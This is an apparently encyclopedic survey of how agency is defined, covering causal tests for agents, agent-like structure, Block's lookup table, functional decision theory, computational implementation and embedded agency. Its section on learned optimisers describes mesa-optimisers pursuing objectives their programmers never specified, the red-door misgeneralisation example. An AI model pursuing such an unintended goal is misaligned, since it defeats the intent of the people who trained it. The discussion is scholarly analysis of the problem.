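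Applying the algorithm to a real system is harder still. Commenting on zac_kenton's summary, also titled *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey objected that someone must first decide which parts of a physical system count as its policy, and doubted that this can be done formally. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Roman Leventov, in a commentary on *Discovering Agents*, argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately, it is purely a product of the modeller's imagination. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied to Carey that repeated trials provide a natural division between variables and mechanisms. Everitt also held that the experiment's main value is conceptual, since it makes the idea of an agent precise even if nobody can carry out the experiment.

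Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, propose a method that compares what happened with what would have happened if no agent had intervened. It does not require interventions on mechanisms. If a room is warm whatever the weather, and the heater is on only when the weather is bad, a model in which weather does not affect the heater cannot explain the pattern. This suggests that an agent is controlling the heater. However, a thermostat would produce the same data, so the method cannot distinguish a thermostat from a person without further evidence. Compagno and Zennaro also object that treating intentions as variables creates causal loops. This objection has less force against Kenton and colleagues, who allow loops only among mechanisms.

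### Acting for a reason and succeeding by accident

Psychologists use a similar experiment, outcome devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. They train a subject to perform an action that earns an outcome, and then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habitual one continues in response to the same cue. Observers can't tell the two apart until the outcome loses its value. The experiment also classifies particular actions instead of whole systems, which suits people, who act from habit in some situations and for goals in others.

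*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run this experiment on an agent built from a language model. The experimenter can set the reward to zero without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. An agent might pass one version and fail the other, because it has to learn of the unannounced change from experience. A failure to adapt may therefore mean only that the agent did not know about the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows for this by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see.

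### An agent missing from the diagram

Kenton and colleagues use the algorithm to correct a mistaken model of actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses an action *A*, which affects the state *S*, which determines the reward *R*. A critic *Q* predicts the reward for each possible action. The actor is trained to maximise the prediction for the action it takes, *Y* = *Q*(*A*), and the critic is trained to make *Y* match *R*.

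In one apparently reasonable diagram, the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of the machinery. Standard incentive analysis would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's predictions to its utility. In practice, the system does steer towards high-reward states. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this as a reason to doubt incentive analysis in 2019.

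The algorithm finds a terminal arrow from the mechanism of *Y* to the actor's decision rule, so the actor is an agent too, with *Y* as its utility. The critic is a separate agent that aims at accuracy. If actions begin to affect the state differently, the critic adapts, but the actor adapts only after the critic's predictions have changed. The correct diagram has two agents, and an analysis designed for a single agent does not apply to it.

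Neither agent aims at the reward, but the pair seems to. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser diagram in which a single agent chooses *A* to maximise *R*. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that this diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent one, meaning that corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results. It also proves that the single agent responds to every change in the way that maximises expected reward.

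Jørgensen and colleagues also revise the definition. They call a mechanism an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds rationally in every context. This alone would make everything an agent, as in McGregor and colleagues' result. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for agents that behave differently in at least two contexts, which again rules out the rock.

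They illustrated collective agency by simulating five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the error was 89 per cent lower than when assuming that pollution levels would stay the same. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote, which selects the level with the greatest total benefit, the error was 95 per cent lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9 per cent higher. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model assumes for a country.

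### The trained system or the training process

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. After training, engineers often freeze a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. If the network's actions later have different effects, it keeps following the same policy, although training in the new conditions would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not.

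They regard this as an insight because it shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. In the discussion of zac_kenton's summary, Everitt said that a spinal reflex likewise reflects a "decision" by evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. People are what Everitt called "proper agents", because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling trained networks "policies" to avoid prejudging whether they are agents.

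Leventov objects that most readers think of an agent as a physical system, and find it strange to include the history of its creation. A more serious difficulty is that almost any artefact has agency in this inherited sense. A bread knife would have had a different blade if bread were as hard as wood, but this does not help us predict what the knife will do. Similarly, knowing that training would have produced a different network in other conditions does not let us predict how the existing network will behave in them. It is more useful to know that the network itself will not adapt.

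### Adapting within a single run

A network with frozen weights may still change its behaviour in response to what it observes. Three such networks in the mouse's position could behave differently. The habitual network always goes right. The sighted network sees the cheese and heads for it. The learning network cannot see the cheese, but it tries both directions, stores the results, and comes to choose whichever direction has led to the cheese more often.

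If the cheese moves to the left, the habitual network still goes right. The sighted network goes left, but only its input has changed, and its rule is still to head for the cheese. A better test is to alter the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its choice. The sighted network will keep choosing the direction of the cheese and usually miss it. The learning network will learn that the other direction now works better, even though its weights stay the same.

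Whether the learning network has changed its policy depends on how "policy" is defined. In the strict sense, a policy maps every possible history, including all earlier trials, to actions, and that mapping has not changed. But the network's rule for choosing within a trial has changed because of what happened in earlier trials. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the influence of observations on a system's actions and their influence on its choice of policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we must agree on which changes count before we can call any system adaptive.

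Kenton and colleagues' example supports counting changes that happen between trials, since their mouse learns about the ice and the cheese from repeated experience. By that standard, the learning network is an agent despite its frozen weights. The planner in the maze is similar, because its route changes when the exit does, although its program stays the same.

Experiments confirm that frozen networks can learn in this way. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a frozen model predicted the effects of actions under combinations of rules absent from its training. Its accuracy rose from 31.6 per cent with no context to 69.3 per cent with 256 items of context. But under one unfamiliar rule, the model often predicted movement through a gate that should have blocked it. Fast adaptation also fits the formalism poorly. Leventov points out that people can change their policy after a single event, whereas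 mechanisms in a mechanised graph are assumed to stay fixed within each trial.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and which changes in its environment and goals it adapts to. This removes the need to choose between the training process and the trained network as the agent. Training adapts the policy over many updates, and the resulting network may also adapt within a run, though not necessarily towards the same outcome.

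A system that has a goal may also fail to adapt because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier approaches, including the causal definition, for not separating goals from ability. They measure how much a model improves on random behaviour, as a fraction of the improvement it could achieve by fully using its abilities. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse than their performance on the separate parts of such tasks predicted, often because they took too few measurements.

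A system that keeps succeeding when the effects of its actions change must have some way of tracking the change. *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that such a system would need a world model, which a thermostat can do without, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a version of this claim for certain decision problems. The causal definition specifies only how behaviour responds to changes, not what kind of program produces the response.

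## The view that agency is a kind of internal algorithm

Another view defines agency by how a system works out what to do. An agent runs a program that contains a world model, a way of finding plans, and a representation of what the agent values, which the program uses to rank the outcomes the model predicts. Together these parts make up agent-like structure. Of the three programs in the maze, only the planner has this structure. Its world model is the map of the maze, it finds plans by searching for routes, and the mark at the exit represents what it values. The wall-following rule and the lookup table are not agents on this view, however reliably they get out.

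LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* (2026), a topic page on an online forum, traces the debate about such structure to 2019, when the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define these terms so that the claim was both true and useful. For example, defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim trivially true.

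In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) made this question more precise. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. Wentworth wants to prove that such a system contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as systems grow larger or optimise more strongly. The steering has to be robust to rule out cases like viruses. As commenters on the post pointed out, a virus can make a whole population cough without modelling or planning anything, but it stops succeeding once people develop immunity or vaccines.

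Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. The process need not try every action in turn, but it must be a separate module that exchanges almost nothing except goals and plans with the rest of the system. The world model must also be a module, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Proving only that a system behaves as if it had these modules would not be enough.

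Alex Flint objected in a comment that good performance does not require separate modules. Flint described a program that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples a batch of world models. It scores each model and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to those with better scores. It eventually reaches the same plan as a program that models the world first and plans afterwards, but it needs more computation and never stores an overall model of the world. This is a good objection to Wentworth's modules, but it does not show that a system can do without a world model in the broader sense of information for predicting the effects of its actions. Flint's program uses such information at every step.

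### What a theorem would need

In 2024, Alex Altair, who led a research project on the problem, set out the parts of a possible theorem:

- The environment class is the set of possible worlds in which every policy runs. It must be varied, because simple rules can succeed in a narrow class. In mazes without loops, for example, keeping to the left wall always leads to the exit eventually.
- The policy class consists of programs with a memory that they update at each step. A bare mapping from histories to actions would have no internal structure to measure.
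- The performance threshold δ is the furthest a policy may fall short of ideal performance, judged across all the environments up to time *t*.
- The description-length limit *n* is the greatest number of bits the program may occupy. It must leave room for an ideal agent, since otherwise there might be no policy that performs well.
- The degree of structure, struct(π), runs from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

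The threshold and the length limit act as filters, and the policies that pass both form the set

POL(*t*, δ, *n*) = { π : shortfall(π, *t*) ≤ δ and len(π) ≤ *n* }

Altair's theorem would supply a function ε such that every policy in this set satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

Anyone who knew a program's length, running time and performance could then calculate the minimum degree of agent-like structure it must have. The inequality always holds if ε is 1, so the theorem is informative only if ε can become small. Ideally, for any fixed *n*, ε would approach zero as *t* grows and δ shrinks.

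This is not yet a conjecture, because the performance measure and struct are undefined. Altair also allows that some policies might perform perfectly without any agent-like structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting. Flint's program, which is short and eventually performs as well as a program with separate modules, is a counterexample if struct requires separate modules, but not if struct requires only that the system somehow uses predictions. Some narrower results already exist. For example, *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that an agent's policy and goal suffice to identify a world model.

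### Learned optimisers

A program may have agent-like structure even if nobody designed it to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training a neural network is optimisation in this sense, because the learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the weights. The trained network may or may not be an optimiser itself. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

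Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser. The learning algorithm selects networks by a base objective, such as reward, while a mesa-optimiser selects its outputs by a mesa-objective, which the programmers did not specify. Suppose a system is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a system that aims for red things will navigate competently to the wrong place.

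Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective. A mesa-optimiser's goal is therefore a fact about its program, and its behaviour is only evidence of that goal. This evidence can be weak. In the red-door example, a network that turned towards red by reflex, without comparing alternatives, could make the same mistake as one that searched for routes to red objects. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

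A short program that searches can handle many situations, which is one reason to expect training to produce search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that this reason is much weaker for modern neural networks, because training does not strongly favour short programs and each network has a fixed amount of computation. Researchers have to look inside a given network to find out whether it plans.

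### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one kind of optimisation, which he calls selection. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each and outputs the best, so only its final choice matters. A control process acts in the world and gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly several paths and keep the best. A process counts as selection because of what happens inside it, whereas a control process can work in any way that steers events effectively.

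Demski arranges some examples by how agent-like they seem. A bottle cap has no real sensors. A thermostat corrects the temperature it measures, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but it probably sets its course by formula. If so, it has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A chess program faces a control problem, since every move in a real game counts, but it solves it by selecting among many imagined continuations. Demski considers the chess program clearly agent-like but thinks systems become agent-like somewhere earlier in this order.

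The best way we know to build powerful controllers is to put selection inside them, as in the chess program and the maze planner. Such a system selects a plan using its model but carries it out in the world, so a plan that looks excellent may still fail if the model is faulty. Control can also occur inside selection, because a good search must decide which option to examine next and cannot recover the computing time it spends. Demski was unsure whether the distinction separates two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one. Either way, the missile is a problem for anyone who equates agent-like structure with search, since a formula can also turn a world model and a target into a course of action.

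*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* avoids this problem by requiring that an agent produce plans but not specifying how it does so. It defines an agent by a goal, a policy generator, a memory, and an interface with the environment (the available actions and observations). The policy generator determines courses of action while the system runs, so a robot whose engineers fixed its trajectory in advance is not an agent. The definition also excludes language models that keep no memory between uses and Kubernetes operators, which are programs that apply known corrections to keep a cluster of computers in a desired state.

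This definition does not include a world model as a separate component, because a language model may contain the relevant knowledge only implicitly and may learn what a tool does by trying it. It is a conceptual scheme and lacks the precision that Altair's theorem would need. It also treats policy generation as a matter of degree, ranging from fixed procedures through planners to systems that handle open-ended goals. A sharp line would be hard to defend, since a network with frozen weights has a fixed policy in the strict sense. During a run, it generates a particular course of action. We would have to know how it arrives at that course to distinguish it from a robot with an enormous stock of prepared trajectories.

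### The argument from lookup tables

The best-known argument that internal workings matter uses a machine with such a stock of prepared responses. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines that programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party's remarks make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each further remark, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

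Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. His moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own intelligence. Block accepts that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour does not count as intelligence. If agency requires planning, the same reasoning applies to the table that stores the maze planner's answers.

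The obvious difficulty is the size of the list. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so even a machine nobody could build is a counterexample. This is fair as an objection to a definition, but the size of the list can still help us work out what an actual system is doing.

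Suppose a system receives two ten-digit numbers one digit at a time and must then give their sum. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, a lookup table of the answers needs 10<sup>20</sup> rows. Each row must hold a sum of up to eleven digits, which takes about 34 bits, so the table would occupy more than 400 million terabytes. The method children learn at school takes a few lines of code. If a program fits on an ordinary computer and can add any two such numbers, we can infer that it does not store all the answers.

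We can draw a similar conclusion from a limited number of tests. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates the length of the shortest table that could pass them. If the table has *M* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the *i*-th distinct entry appears *m*<sub>*i*</sub> times, the most efficient code has a total length of

*L* = Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*M* / *m*<sub>*i*</sub>)

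For a million tests in which every input and output is different, the lookup table has two million entries of about 21 bits each, or 5.2 megabytes. A shorter program that passes every test cannot be a lookup table of this kind. The formula assumes that the table stores its inputs. A table that lists every possible case in a fixed order need not store them, so its minimum length could be lower.

A limit on length still allows many kinds of program. A short program that passes a test of addition may compute some other function that agrees with addition on the tested inputs. It may also be a hybrid, like the school method, which combines a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums with a rule for carrying. Even a program that does add is not an agent. Block describes another machine that could meet a limit on length, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles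 in that person's body. Its program would not have to grow for longer conversations, because it would solve the same equations throughout. Block thinks that this machine too would lack intelligence. In Altair's scheme, the performance threshold and the variety of environments would have to exclude all the non-agents that the length limit allows.

Adding a limit on resources does not save a purely behavioural definition either. Block considers a proposal to count sensible responses as intelligent only if the system produces them without its search growing exponentially, and points out that this is a condition on internal processing.

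### Whether the table is an agent after all

*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the machine might be intelligent. If scientists ever write a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, much as software tools rewrite programs to run faster, so programmers would not have to think up the replies. He thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program.

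Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and identifies beliefs, desires and intelligence with the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. A common objection is that a lookup table is static, because all its responses are written down in advance. Pelczar replies that its responses still depend on its history, because each input determines which part of the table applies next. He also imagines that a demon wrote down all the possible states of his brain before he was born, and then moved his brain from one state to the next according to those notes. Pelczar argues that he would still have a mind, so it cannot matter that someone recorded the responses beforehand.

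These replies show that neither a mechanical origin nor advance preparation disqualifies the table from being an agent, but the conversion may still remove something that agency requires. Converting the maze planner into a table preserves its moves but removes the comparison of routes, which is what makes the planner an agent according to the internal view. Someone who thinks agency consists in the right inputs and outputs will still call the table an agent, and the example alone cannot settle the disagreement.

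Another reply is that the agent was whatever built the table. Garrabrant's fuller conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Even a program that printed every possible table would not be a counterexample, because somebody would have to search the output for a table that worked. Block notes that a table of sensible replies could logically arise by chance, but no one would expect to fill 10<sup>20</sup> rows correctly that way. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it also means that agent-like behaviour is a poor guide to whether the program itself has agent-like architecture. The planning may have finished before the system began to run, as in Kenton and colleagues' claim that the training process is the agent.

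When conditions change, it matters whether the planning happens now or happened in the past. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* imagines two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by computing the best strategy and the other by looking it up. If there are more possible inputs than the table can hold, the two must differ on some of them. A commenter replied that knowing which algorithm a system runs is almost always more important for predicting it than knowing whether it is a table. The maze example supports this, since the planner and the wall-following rule have different policies although neither is a table.

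## The view that an agent is a computation running in the physical world

Those who say that an agent is a system running the right kind of program assume that there is a fact about which program a physical system runs, and that each agent is a single system. Both assumptions are open to doubt, because some philosophers have argued that even a rock runs every program, and one program can run on two computers at once. Writers who identify the agent with the computation itself must address both problems. On their view, the agent exists wherever the physical world carries out the computation, which may be in several places.

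### Choosing as settling the output of a function

The view grew out of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts, recommends whichever action has the best effects. It treats a decision as a physical act that one body performs once. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested treating a decision as the output of a program instead.

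Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines an AI system that knows its own source code, *S*. Its input *X* contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output *Y*. If *S* returns *Y*, every program that calls *S* with the input *X* receives *Y*, and so does every program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as *S*. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains *S*. The system works out how the programs it cares about would run for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with causal decision theory, in which the agent models its decision as if nothing had caused it.

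Dai's first example shows how far the theory departs from ordinary reasoning. An AI system has 100 dollars, and a very good predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the system 10,000 dollars, provided that the system would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss. But the output of *S* determines both how the system answers the request and what the predictor expects it to answer. If *S* returns "pay" on the input "heads", and the predictor makes no mistakes, the system ends with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050. The system should therefore pay, since refusing would leave it with 100 dollars either way.

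The system never discards the possibility that the coin landed tails, which is why the theory is called updateless. *Timeline of decision theory* notes that Dai's post did not yet use the name. The theory still agrees with ordinary learning in ordinary cases. In another of Dai's examples, the system predicts the colours of balls drawn one by one from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best program gives the usual answer, the share of red balls among those that remain.

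Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a closely related theory, in which a rational agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason in exactly the same way, such as two copies of one program. The copies are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each receives a payment, in dollars, that depends on both choices:

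| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Defect | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which equals 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is therefore better by 1,000 dollars whatever *p* is, as long as *p* does not depend on the choice. Causal decision theory assumes that it doesn't, because neither copy can affect the other. Both copies follow this argument, so each gets 1,000 dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption. They conclude that the function should return "cooperate", because both copies run it on the same input and each gets a million dollars if it returns "cooperate" but only 1,000 if it returns "defect".

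The copies do not have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose that hardware faults sometimes make the other copy do the opposite, so that the two choices match with probability *q*. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*q* and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

Evidential decision theory, the other standard account, also recommends cooperating, because learning that it had cooperated would be good news for a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong reason, since not every correlation is a reason to act. They compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, even if its design is different, because both compute the same function. But if both calculators happen to be pink, changing the colour of one would not change the colour of the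 other. Functional decision theorists imagine changes only in what depends on the output of their decision function, and hold everything else fixed.

Functional decision theory gives its most disputed advice when an agent can already see what a predictor has done. Suppose one transparent box contains 1,000 dollars and another contains a million, and the predictor filled the second only because it expected the agent to leave the first. Most decision theorists would take both boxes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would take only the second. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 review, traces their position to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. The dispute is also partly about what the agent is. Taking both boxes gains an extra 1,000 dollars if the agent is the person now standing in front of them. But if the agent is a function whose output the predictor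 also worked out, a function that took both would have found the second box empty.

Neither theory strictly requires that an agent be a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are, and speak of a shared function to simplify their explanation. They also care more about functions than programs, since calculators of different designs can depend on the same sum. If the maze planner's answers were compiled into a lookup table, the planner's decisions would therefore be located in the table as well, even though the table does no planning.

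Such an agent faces a difficulty when it compares its options. A fixed program returns a fixed output for each input. If the program returns "cooperate", it does so as a matter of logic, and a world in which it returns "defect" is as impossible as one in which 6,288 plus 1,048 equals 7,337. Yet the argument for cooperating depends on what would happen in that world. Classical logic can't determine this, because anything follows from a contradiction. A copy that had proved that it cooperates could validly deduce that defecting would earn it a billion dollars, and also that defecting would earn it nothing.

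Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider it a technical problem, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. The comparison works well for an agent that does not yet know what it will do, but less well for one that can predict itself. An agent could instead imagine using a different function, but it would then have to imagine everyone's predictions of it changing to match, which brings back the original problem. The formal version of the theory takes a graph of logical dependencies as given. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such a graph from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

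### When a physical process runs a program

Both theories assume that physical things like the two copies can carry out the same computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that sharing a computation in this way means very little, because every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam's argument assumes little more than that an object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, which lets us label its states however we like.

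A rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>, at four successive moments. The states all differ because the rock's temperature is rising. The wall-following rule produces the moves forward, forward, left and right on the way out of the maze. If we let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> stand for "forward", *r*<sub>3</sub> for "left" and *r*<sub>4</sub> for "right", the rock goes through the same sequence as the rule. With other labels, it goes through the states of the planner or a chess program.

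John Searle similarly argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind his back contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to the world, not a physical feature of it. If he is right and an agent is a computation, then either every object is every agent or things are agents only relative to an observer.

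David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that to run a program, a system must pass through the right sequence of states and must also be such that it would have followed the program if its state or input had been different. If someone had blocked the left branch of the maze, the wall-following rule would have produced a right turn at the junction, but the rock would still have passed from *r*<sub>2</sub> to *r*<sub>3</sub>, which our labels translate as "left". The labels match the program only for the run that actually occurred.

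Chalmers found that this requirement alone is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably enters a new state at each moment, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The rock then has enough dependable states to meet the requirement for any automaton without inputs. The requirement is harder to meet for an automaton with inputs, but a system that has such a dial and keeps a full record of its inputs can meet it for any automaton whose outputs it matches. By that standard, a lookup table could run the same automaton as the planner.

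Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have many parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. To run the planner, a system must hold the map in one place and the candidate routes in another, and a change to the map must change the routes. A rock does not meet these conditions for any fairly complex program. A computer that runs the planner will also run many simpler programs, but this is compatible with the view that agents are computations, which requires only that not every physical system runs every program.

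### Agents made of the same matter as their world

Chalmers's test applies to a system whose boundary and inputs someone has already specified, but an agent that has to find itself in the world cannot start with that information. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, with a fixed channel between the two. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on, so it has no given boundary, which is the problem Biehl raised. It also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts might be modified and might work at cross purposes.

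An embedded agent's model of the world must fit inside the world, so it cannot be complete. Suppose the world consists of ten switches, each on or off, and the agent is four of them. The world has 1,024 possible states but the agent has only 16. Each state of the agent is compatible with 64 states of the world, so no encoding would let the agent's four switches specify all ten. Regular laws could rule out many of the world's states, but a complete model would still have to include the agent's own next choice, and an agent that could predict that choice could do the opposite.

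*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a problem this creates for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that considers a vast class of computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment containing another AIXI is outside that class, and theorems that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, compare the usual separation of agent and environment to mind-body dualism. They warn that an agent may take large risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its memory or the device it runs on.

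The separation also distorts learning, as the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Her example is an AI system whose camera gets covered by a towel. Because the system's hypotheses are about its own observations, "physics changes when every pixel is black" is only slightly more complex than "physics stays the same", and the system will take it seriously if it prefers simple hypotheses. A physicist would find such a law contrived, because covering a camera is an ordinary physical event. Kosoy adds that the system couldn't make sense of a theory like evolution, which concerns events before its first observation.

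### Finding an agent in the universe

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to do without the boundary. Their agent describes the universe from the outside and then looks for places where its own program is running. This requires a precise test of whether a universe runs a given program.

The agent starts with joint beliefs about physics and computations. A hypothesis can describe the physical world in any terms, from tennis balls to quantum fields. The "computational universe" is a list that assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most such lists contain false arithmetic, but an agent with limited computing power cannot tell which ones do. The two kinds of belief are connected because physical events can depend on the outputs of computations. For example, when someone types a sum into a working calculator, the number on the display depends on the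 answer to the sum.

The bridge transform turns these joint beliefs into beliefs about which programs are running. Basically, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different were the program's output different. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a lamp is either red or green. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 1. The two predictions overlap by 0.3, because both give red a probability of at least 0.2 and green a probability of at least 0.1. The bridge transform then gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. The program would certainly be running if the predictions did not overlap at all, while the lamp would provide no evidence that it was running if they were identical.

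An agent can locate itself in a hypothesized world by testing whether that world runs its source code. To learn whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its program with the input "red room" and asks whether the world would look different if the program output "raise the left hand" rather than "raise the right hand". If so, the world runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. This method assumes that the agent has source code, which is reasonable for an AI system, but some biologists deny that organisms have any.

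The test does not count copies. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy of an AI system or two, and whether thicker wires would add more copies. Kosoy answers that there is no such thing as the number of copies. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma are therefore a single agent as long as they receive the same inputs.

Like Chalmers, Kosoy and Appel rely on what would have happened otherwise, but they vary a program's output instead of a physical system's state. Their test excludes the rock because no sensible hypothesis implies that the rock would warm up differently if the planner chose another route. But the bridge transform cannot derive this from physics alone, because each hypothesis already specifies how the physical world depends on computations, and a sufficiently strange one could make the rock depend on the planner.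 The agent has to rule out such hypotheses using evidence and a preference for simpler ones.

### Why ordinary probability fails

If the agent used ordinary probabilities, every program would count as running. Suppose it believes that a program returns 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, and that the output affects nothing in the physical world. The program counts as not running only if its output can change while the physical world stays the same. But changing every 0 to a 1 would raise the probability of 1 to 100 per cent, which contradicts the agent's belief that it is 30 per cent. The bridge transform therefore classes the output as fixed by the physical world and the program as running. The same happens with any other single assignment of probabilities.

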